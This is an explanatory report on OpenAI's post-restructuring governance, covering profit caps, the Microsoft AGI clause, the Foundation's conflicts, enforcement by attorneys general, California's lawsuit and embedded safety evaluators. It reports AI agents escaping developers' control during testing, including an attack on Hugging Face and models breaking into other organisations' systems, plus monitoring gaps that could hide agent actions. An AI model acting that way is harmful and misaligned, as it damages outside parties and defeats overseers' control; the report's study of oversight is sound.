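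OpenAI's description of its structure includes no such clause. The closest thing is the warrant, which would increase the Foundation's share after an extreme success. OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the US government 5% of their equity. Not for Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said whose shares it would use. If the company issued new shares, the Foundation's 26% holding would shrink to 24.7%. If the shares came from the Foundation, its holding would drop to 21% and the other investors would give up nothing.

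### Who would own AGI

A profit cap determines how money is divided but not how the company uses its most powerful systems, so OpenAI's original structure also reserved AGI for the nonprofit. *Not for Private Gain* suggested in April 2025 that the nonprofit could have subsidised access to AGI or handed control of it to a government body. Brockman told Fortune in 2019 that OpenAI could also refuse to license less advanced technology if licensing it would go against the mission.

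VentureBeat reported that the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit would alone decide when OpenAI had "attained AGI", after which Microsoft's rights would not cover the new system. The definition of AGI was vague enough that the directors could declare it early or never. Billions of dollars depended on their decision, so Microsoft had good reason to want someone else involved in making it.

An October 2025 agreement gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any AGI, and requires an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration that AGI has been reached, according to Transformer. Such a declaration would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20%. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth $135 billion that would have been 32.5% without recent funding rounds (OpenAI).

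Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison (2026) reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. Microsoft's gains as a stockholder are not capped. The money OpenAI saves through the cap on payments benefits all its stockholders, not only the Foundation.

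With the reservation gone, AGI belongs to OpenAI Group like any other product. The Foundation can still try to influence its use through the directors it appoints and the safety committee. But no event now transfers the technology to the charity, and the company no longer has a commercial reason to settle what counts as AGI.

### Votes that directors with a stake could not cast

The 2019 rule barred directors with a financial stake from some votes, including those on payouts to investors and employees. A director who stood to receive $5 million from a payout, for example, could not vote on it.

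The voting rule supported the profit cap, because someone with a financial stake might want a high cap, a generous reading of it, or to pay investors sooner than necessary, which leaves less money for safety research. The restructuring removed the caps and, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, the voting rule. The settlement's looser requirements on independence and conflicts of interest replaced that rule. Altman was reportedly not taking equity in the new company, which removes one obvious conflict.

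Hoffman's position in 2019 shows a limit of such rules. He sat on the nonprofit's board while his charitable foundation was an investor in OpenAI. Any gains would have gone to charity rather than to him, but he might still have wanted his foundation to do well. The whole OpenAI Foundation is now in a similar position.

### Whether caps keep capital away

OpenAI's main argument against the cap is that its mission needs more money than investors will provide if their returns are capped. Taylor wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the recapitalization would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required. The sums OpenAI has raised at different stages somewhat support this argument.

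| When | Money raised or committed | Limit on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Years as a nonprofit | $130.5 million in donations | No investors |
| 2019 to 2023 | About $13 billion from Microsoft | Capped |
| Late 2024 | $6.6 billion | Capped, but investors reportedly required OpenAI to remove the cap |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | Caps still in force when investors committed, with a restructuring planned |
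| March 2026 | $122 billion | None |

The last two sums come from *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (Rai, 2026). Donations were clearly inadequate, but it is much less clear that investment with capped profits was. Microsoft committed its $13 billion under the caps. The investors of 2024 and 2025 also committed money before the caps were removed, but they probably expected a restructuring to remove them, so Microsoft's investment is better evidence. The record sum in 2026 followed the removal of the caps, but investors were putting large sums into AI generally, and Anthropic raised close to $100 billion that year.

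Removing the profit cap has not guaranteed demand from investors either. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion. According to Mint, it had found less than half of the money by November, when it was seeking $20 billion. Investors were worried about the cost of data centres and were waiting to see how Anthropic's shares would sell.

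How a cap on returns affects an investor depends on what she expects. Suppose she invests $1 billion and thinks there is a 50% chance of losing it all, a 49% chance of tripling it and a 1% chance of a 200-fold return. Without a cap, the investment is worth $3.47 billion on average. If returns are capped at ten times the investment, it is worth $1.57 billion. But if she thinks a 200-fold return is impossible, the cap costs her nothing. The investors who most dislike a cap are therefore those who take seriously the possibility of the very large returns it is meant to limit.

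OpenAI could still have attracted such an investor by offering her a larger stake for the same money. In this example she would want more than twice as much, which would be expensive for a company that needs a lot of cash. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI would burn another $40 billion in 2027. The capital objection is therefore about how much it costs to raise money, which matters when a company needs this much.

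Giving each investor a separate cap also creates a practical problem that may matter as much. The stakes are no longer interchangeable, as shares must be to trade on a stock exchange. A company could solve this with a limit on total profits, such as a windfall clause, which would apply equally to every share. OpenAI's case against individually negotiated caps is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had to give up every limit on profit.

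### A charity that depends on the share price

A rarely mentioned advantage of OpenAI's old profit cap was that the nonprofit's directors could judge an ordinary release without much thought for the nonprofit's finances. The nonprofit gained very little from a rise in the company's value until the company became enormously profitable. By contrast, the Foundation's 26% stake gave it a direct interest in the company's value from the first day.

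The Foundation's wealth of $167 billion at the end of 2025 consisted almost entirely of claims on OpenAI. If a long delay to a model lowered the share price by 10%, the Foundation would lose almost $20 billion on the September estimate of close to $200 billion. That is nearly 20 years of grants at the rate it planned for 2026. A Foundation director could therefore oppose the delay for the sake of medical research, which makes the financial argument more respectable than an investor's wish to be richer, and possibly harder to resist.

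Unlike investors, the directors don't keep the money. A large stake also does not rule out caution, since OpenAI paused training and shelved a model in September 2026 while trying to sell shares at a $1.4 trillion valuation. But the Foundation still fails the strict test for mission accountability, which requires overseers with no stake in the profits. Anthropic's trust comes closer to meeting it because its trustees own no shares in the company.

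#### What the Foundation spends

The OpenAI nonprofit's spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI created its commercial arm, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It gave away $7.6 million in 2024. Most of the $41 million it granted in 2025 came from a fund for community organisations, which gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits (Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026).

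In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pledged at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved that much in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The foundation lists life sciences, AI resilience and civil society as its first programmes. It has committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience without saying by when, and at $1 billion a year that would take 25 years.

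Not for Private Gain compares the planned $1 billion with the 5% of assets that American private foundations must spend each year. The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so the rule doesn't apply to it, but 5% of $200 billion would be $10 billion. A new grantmaker needs time to hire people and find good projects, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. But OpenAI's leaders expect AGI soon, and Taylor's best argument for the stake was that the money would arrive before AGI.

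The Foundation could also end up paying for things the company would otherwise have bought. The Foundation is a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, whereas Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed from their corporate funds. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid to join, the Foundation's contribution saved money for all the company's stockholders, and less than a quarter of that saving went to the Foundation.

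Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people focus on whether the wealth serves a charitable purpose. He thinks whether the product serves humanity is just as important. The Foundation could give away $10 billion a year and still fail its mission if OpenAI released a model that did far more harm than the grants did good.

#### The planned flotation

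OpenAI filed for an initial public offering (IPO) in June 2026. Later that month, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman might wait for a $1 trillion valuation. In September, Altman gave a different reason for waiting, telling Fortune that going public would be "ill-advised" while the company needed more time for safety and alignment. By December, OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

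Both reasons may be true. The report about the valuation came before the attack on Hugging Face, so safety was probably not the only motive at first, but the attack gave OpenAI a much stronger safety reason to wait. Brockman told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company had a "pretty rough" first half of the year, which would have been a poor time to sell shares.

A public share offering would make the Foundation's conflict more visible and perhaps sharper. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's stake of about 22% is worth around $275 billion, and daily share prices would show how much a pause had reduced that value. Before the offering, the Foundation would also have reason to avoid bad news that might lower the price.

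After a listing, though, the Foundation could become more independent. Its power to appoint directors comes from its Class N shares, so it could sell much of its ordinary stock and still choose the board. It would then have cash for grants and less to lose from a delayed release. But it would also share less in the gains from an extreme success, and sharing those gains was the other purpose of limiting profit. Selling on a fixed schedule, such as $10 billion of shares a year whatever the price, would also give its directors less reason to worry about the share price when they decide on a release.

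## Who can enforce the mission: attorneys general, shareholders and courts

If the OpenAI Foundation's directors let a dangerous release go ahead because a delay would lower the share price, they break their duty to the mission. They will face no consequences unless someone finds out, has *standing* (the right to bring a particular claim in court) and thinks a lawsuit is worth the trouble. Courts limit standing so that directors don't have to answer to everyone who dislikes a decision, but this leaves most of the people a public mission should benefit unable to enforce it.

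| Possible enforcer | Right to enforce the mission | Information | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Supervise the OpenAI Foundation as a charity | Notices, meetings and subpoenas | Voters elect them to protect the public, but their states also gain from AI companies |
| Stockholders | Can sue a PBC's directors over how they balance interests, if they own enough shares | Public filings and some company records | Most want higher returns |
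| Donors and founders | Usually none, unless a gift came with conditions | Depends on how long they stayed involved | Loyalty to the original purpose, sometimes mixed with rivalry |
| Employees | None as employees | More than anyone else outside management | Concern about safety, but also jobs and shares to protect |
| Members of the public | None, though they can sue over harm to themselves | Very little | They bear the risk, but few would pay for a lawsuit |

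### Stockholders with $2 million

Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a PBC's shares may sue its directors for failing to balance the interests they must consider. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

For a listed company worth $1.5 trillion, a 2% stake would be $30 billion, which hardly anyone could put together. The lower threshold of $2 million is about 0.00013% of the company, so thousands of investors can sue. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. OpenAI Group is not yet listed, so its stockholders still need 2%, or $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Microsoft and the Foundation own that much, but very few individuals could.

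After a company goes public, many stockholders have the right to sue under section 367, but nearly all of them profit when the company does. A stockholder who thinks the directors released a model too late can sue as easily as one who thinks they released it too early, and has a better financial reason to do so. Anthropic's trust cannot sue under section 367 because its one share has no economic value.

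A charity or a wealthy critic could buy $2 million of Anthropic shares to gain the right to sue. The money would stay invested, so the main costs would be legal fees and the risk that the shares fall. In the usual kind of suit, a stockholder must already have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so the buyer would have to invest before anything went wrong. The buyer would then have to show that the directors had failed section 365's lenient test, and would probably lose. But Delaware also lets stockholders with a proper purpose inspect some company records, such as board minutes, which may be more useful to a critic than the lawsuit.

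OpenAI's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions. Section 367 restricts suits over how directors balance competing interests, but directors who counted lost revenue in a safety decision would have broken this separate rule, so a court might let someone with a single share sue. A stockholder would still have to object to a decision that had made her money. The Foundation is the one large stockholder with a duty to object, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board and would be suing themselves.

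### What the attorneys general can do

A charity has no owners to object if its directors neglect its purpose, so states make a public official responsible for enforcing it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice says the beneficiaries are "all of humanity", but only voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect the attorney general. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets there, even if they are incorporated elsewhere.

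The agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI adds some specific rights. OpenAI Group's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of a committee of the Foundation's board twice a year. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to any of four things:

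- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to the company's mission in its certificate;
- an amendment that takes away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially weakens its Class N shares in some other way;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Three weeks is a short time, given that Delaware took more than a year to review the restructuring, with help from outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. But California's 21 days start only when the Foundation has supplied all the material facts, so an official who finds some missing can gain time by asking for them. The attorney general can also hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

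#### What the agreement leaves out

The notice period gives the attorney general time to object to a change but no power to veto it. If he thinks a change would harm the mission and the Foundation won't drop it, he has to persuade a judge to stop it. He cannot appoint or remove directors himself, and OpenAI does not have to warn him before it releases a model, signs a military contract or restarts a training run. The Foundation pays for experts only when they review one of the four listed changes, so California would have to pay for specialists to study a failed safety test.

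The agreement between the attorney general and the OpenAI nonprofit lists no penalties. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where a judge would have to decide what OpenAI should do about a breach. No one else is a party to the agreement, so an outside group that spots a breach can do little more than tell the attorney general or the nonprofit.

California agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and omitted nothing material, and it reserved all its other rights. If OpenAI misled the state, the attorney general could argue that his promise no longer held and potentially seek to undo the restructuring. But a judge would be very reluctant to undo it after investors relied on the new structure to put in $122 billion in March 2026 alone, and a challenge becomes harder as OpenAI sells more shares.

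The promises that are easiest to enforce in court tend to be the least important. A judge can quickly establish whether OpenAI published a report or held a meeting. But to enforce the mission-only rule, the attorney general would need evidence of what directors considered, because they could have approved the same release for a good reason or a bad one.

#### Why an attorney general might hesitate

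In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta said he had secured the proper use of charitable assets, priority for safety, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay "right here in California". The third has little to do with benefiting humanity. It is normal for a state official to want this, but it shows that he was also bargaining for California's economy.

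California now has even more at stake financially. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of which went to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That money helped turn a state budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Delaware collects fees from companies that incorporate there. An attorney general who pushes too hard could reduce the state's tax revenue, but could lose votes by doing nothing about a widely reported accident.

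These economic interests did not stop Bonta from suing OpenAI. They may matter more in disputes that voters are not watching, such as whether the Foundation has enough staff.

### Musk v. Altman

Donors to an American charity usually cannot sue over what it does later. Elon Musk had given OpenAI $38 million through an intermediary and left its board in 2018, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). In 2024 he sued anyway, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity" by building a for-profit business out of it. Microsoft was also a defendant. Musk's claims included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that one has no right to).

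Musk asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. A jury of nine in Oakland took less than two hours to agree that he had sued too late. The verdict, on 18 May 2026, was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she accepted it at once and dismissed all of Musk's claims.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. Any harm therefore had to date from after August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known much sooner because he had been so closely involved in its early work. That argument fits the history, since in early 2018 Musk had proposed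 taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla.

The verdict established only that Musk sued too late. Musk is right that the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its charitable duties, but he goes much too far when he says nobody who followed the case could doubt the answer. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, was also wrong to say the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

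Musk said he would appeal to the federal Ninth Circuit court. His company xAI has a separate appeal there, in a case about data centre trade secrets. International Business Times covered both disputes in one article, and its headline alone could easily lead readers to confuse them.

#### Gradual change and time limits

A deadline of two or three years to sue works better for a sudden theft than for a slow change of purpose. A donor who objects to a series of small changes may find each lawsuit either too early or too late. If Musk had sued in 2019, when OpenAI created its capped-profit arm, a judge might well have asked what harm it had done. By the time investors were pressing OpenAI to remove the caps, the deadline for challenging that first step had passed.

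Attorneys general have more time to sue. California's Government Code gives the state's attorney general ten years to bring a case over the misuse of charitable assets. Attorney General Rob Bonta could in principle have challenged changes that Musk could not, but he agreed not to object to the largest of them.

The trial benefited the public mainly by revealing information, including Kolter's testimony and the records of directors' stakes in OpenAI's suppliers. Musk had a commercial reason to sue, having founded the rival company xAI in 2023, but the evidence is useful whatever his reasons were. Still, lawsuits like this are an unreliable safeguard because they depend on a billionaire rival being angry enough to sue.

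### Employees and everyone else

Employees usually learn of a problem first, but working at OpenAI does not give them the right to sue over its mission. Some of Anthropic's staff are now in a stronger position, because an engineer with $2 million of ordinary shares owns enough stock to sue under section 367. But she would be suing her own employer, probably using confidential documents, over a decision that may have raised the value of her shares.

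It would be much easier for her to tell a public official what she knows. When Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, it asked anyone with information about such incidents to come forward (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). This request connects the people who know the most with an official who can sue. It works only if employees feel safe coming forward, and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say their former colleagues do not.

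Outsiders can sue over harm to themselves. Hugging Face is the most obvious candidate to sue OpenAI, but Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* notes that Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia makes the chips that AI developers need, so it has little reason to want a lawsuit against OpenAI. Even if Hugging Face sued and won, it would get money for its own losses and no say over how OpenAI tests the next model.

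People who can't enforce the mission themselves have to persuade an attorney general to act. California's attorney general can also let a private person sue on the public's behalf, but may refuse. Persuasion has worked before. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control after months of public letters and petitions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The timing helped, because OpenAI still needed them not to object to its restructuring. Now that the restructuring has closed, OpenAI has much less to gain from pleasing them.

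### California's lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. His office served the subpoena about a month later, and on 16 November he sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation.

Neither of California's claims against OpenAI is based on the company's mission, and the state could bring both against a developer that had never been a charity. The first, according to International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), uses California's law against unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The state says that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models. In the second claim, the state says that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered many people and that its value to society did not justify the danger.

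Bonta has not given up his power to enforce the mission, and he probably had practical reasons for choosing these claims. To prove deception, the state can compare what OpenAI said about its monitoring with what its engineers did. To prove a breach of the mission-only rule, it would need to know what the directors discussed, if they discussed the tests at all. Still, after the worst known failure since the restructuring, he relied on ordinary business law instead of the special duties he had negotiated a year earlier.

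The first claim may make OpenAI's voluntary promises more useful. The California Attorney General's office says in its complaint that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that it had strict controls. If a judge agrees that this was deceptive, a published safety policy would carry legal risk even when no statute requires the company to follow it. Companies might then keep their promises or make fewer of them.

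#### What California could win

The state asks for penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two defendants would together owe about $400,000 if it counted the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI admits losing control of its agents, $85 million if it counted each of the 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack, and $5 billion if it counted one million misled customers. Half of any penalty would come from the Foundation, so the official who supervises the charity would be taking money out of it.

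California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from its risky practices. That may yield little, because OpenAI spends far more than it earns.

An injunction, a court order to change how the company works, could matter more than the money. A judge might require outside approval before OpenAI resumes a test that has gone wrong. No public official can demand that under the restructuring agreements. But the state first has to win its case or settle on good terms. No court has ruled yet, and OpenAI may have trained several new models by the time one does.

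OpenAI's objection that the lawsuit singles it out has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems during testing. But that is a stronger reason to sue Anthropic too than to not sue OpenAI.

#### Who told the state what

The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI told CBS News that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office to share information and will continue to do so. A judge has not tested the complaint's claims.

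If California is right, the October 2025 agreement seems to have worked poorly. OpenAI had promised the state regular meetings and timely information. At least two quarterly meetings should have taken place before the attack in July 2026, but Not For Private Gain found nothing public about when the two sides met or what they discussed. Perhaps OpenAI's managers did not mention the earlier escapes, did not know about them, or were not asked. The state needed a formal investigation to learn things that the meetings might have revealed.

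Iowa's attorney general leads a group of 15 states seeking information from OpenAI about the attack. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press. None of these cases depends on OpenAI's mission either, and only California and Delaware negotiated the right to regular meetings.

### The annual mission report

Delaware requires a PBC to report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to its stockholders. Under terms it agreed to, OpenAI must release a public report at least once a year to "demonstrate its progress toward its mission".

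The agreement gives no exact date for the first report. It was due in late October 2026 if the year runs from the closing of the restructuring, but OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the calendar year. Not For Private Gain found no report when it checked in September. There has been no news of one since, although OpenAI could have published it without attracting much attention. If OpenAI has missed the deadline, this is one of the few breaches that a judge could remedy quickly.

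The agreement is vague about the contents, which matter more than the date. OpenAI could satisfy the wording with a glossy account of medical grants and new users. Not For Private Gain expects philanthropy to feature heavily and has asked for eight other subjects to be covered. Several concern how the Foundation supervises the company, such as when the safety committee learned of each incident, how it responded, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. Not For Private Gain also wants figures for the committee's funding and staff, so that readers can compare one year with the next.

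OpenAI has no duty to cover any of this in its reports. But the attorneys general will probably meet its managers again within three months of any report, and without any cost or lawsuit they could say then what they expect the next report to contain.

### Reviews by OpenAI's critics

Because OpenAI has published little, most of what outsiders know about its compliance comes from people who opposed the restructuring. The most thorough account is Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review. Its authors work for Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, two groups that campaign on AI safety.

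They marked 13 commitments as met or presumed met and three as potentially broken: the mission-only rule, free resources for the Foundation, and an independent majority on the company's board. They thought OpenAI had partly kept its promise to reduce risks to teenagers, and could not tell whether it had set up three required board committees. The last two commitments, the annual report and a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, were not yet due. Paul Christiano became that director soon afterwards.

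The paper is critical of OpenAI but gives it credit where possible, and describes Kolter's testimony about delayed models as encouraging. Its weakest finding is probably the one on the mission-only rule, which relies on the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. These are good evidence that OpenAI tested its models badly, but weak evidence that any director put money first, since people who care only about safety can also make mistakes.

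The *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026 is harsher and less careful. Its criticism of OpenAI for closing four safety teams in about two years is reasonable, but it wrongly says that the agreement requires the Foundation to give its safety committee proper staff and resources. The agreement requires the company to provide whatever the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the Foundation never asked for investigators, the company has not broken that promise. The fault would lie with the Foundation's directors, and almost no one except the two attorneys general could sue them for it.

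## Audits, evaluators and laws that bind every developer

Two attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's mission because OpenAI chose to begin as a charity. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also want to build AI that outperforms people, but none of them has a mission that outsiders can enforce. A legal duty binds every company it covers, including those that would never have volunteered, and a company can't drop it after changing its mind, as it often can with a promise.

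### Developers with no mission body

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting one. The laboratory is now part of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation with two founders who together hold most of the votes. Meta has a similar structure and is controlled by Mark Zuckerberg, who says he wants to build superintelligence.

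xAI once had slightly more. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a form similar to Delaware's PBC. By May 2024 it had given up that status, in the same year that Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. It needed no public official's consent, and few people noticed until the press reported the change in 2025. The public probably lost little, because the directors of a benefit corporation have so much freedom anyway. Still, xAI could withdraw its promise easily because nobody outside the company had a say in it. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which Musk controls.

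All three developers publish safety frameworks and can rewrite them. The argument for a public duty applies to these developers as much as to OpenAI.

### Four questions about an outside check

An inspector who depends on the company, sees too little or reports only to managers may reassure the public without protecting it. The table compares the main arrangements on these points and on what happens after a bad finding.

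| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | What the inspector may see | Who gets the findings | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The company chooses; it pays some, and others may use their own funds | Whatever the company agrees to | The company, then the public after redactions | Nothing automatic |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The company | Everything reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | The company; the state and the public get a redacted copy | A fine, if the attorney general sues and wins |
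| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No inspector required | – | The company reports on itself to the state and the public | A fine of up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No inspector required | – | The company reports on itself to the state and the public | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Companies could volunteer for review by a private body that the state had approved | Whatever that body required | That body, which would report to the state | Loss of a certificate that helped in some lawsuits |
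| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | The European Commission | Documents and the model itself, including source code | The Commission | Orders to fix, restrict or recall the model, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The company chooses | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing enforceable |

In California and New York, developers must publish a safety framework, describe the risks of new models and report serious incidents, but no independent party has to check what they write. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move beyond self-reporting towards external verification. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits* summarises a New York bill that would add yearly outside checks. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026.

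The European Commission has the strongest powers in the table. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act, but it still has to obey the Act. Under the code, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it is unclear what counts as appropriate. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may do little about models that developers use only internally.

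The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also covers developers that have no mission body. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed it, agreeing to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and President Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing" (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). It has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing new evaluators in November (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

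The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has opened an inquiry into the whole industry, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The commission can demand documents and act against companies that deceive customers, regardless of their founding documents, but it does not approve models before release.

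### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators usually test a model shortly before its release. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for longer and has access to training data, monitoring records and staff, should be able to check such a fix.

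Dario Amodei pledged in September 2026 to give evaluators access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's, and to let them publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI. In private, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals. That fear is reasonable, but the details of how a company trains a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

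#### Anthropic's first evaluator

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already had a joint business group with Accenture under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a rule that would exclude Accenture.

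Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has previously worked with control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. Anthropic could hold back a report by Faculty, its first inspector, if Faculty counts as a new firm.

Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face attack, published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. These reviews are useful, but METR was checking an account written by Anthropic, rather than working inside the company and choosing what to look for.

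#### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI tried a form of embedded evaluation before Altman made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, each had one researcher at the company. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions.

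External evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

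The separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also short of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

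On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
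| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo's terms improve on those of the summer exercise. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential. They let readers tell whether the evaluators found no problem or were unable to look for one.

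Outside assessors still have much less access than employees. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read Slack, where employees talk to each other (Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, a copy of an NPR report).

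These limits matter for failures like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator who read employees' messages might have questioned their advice to let the tests continue, but one who saw only agreed data about agreed models probably would not have known about it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's primary function.

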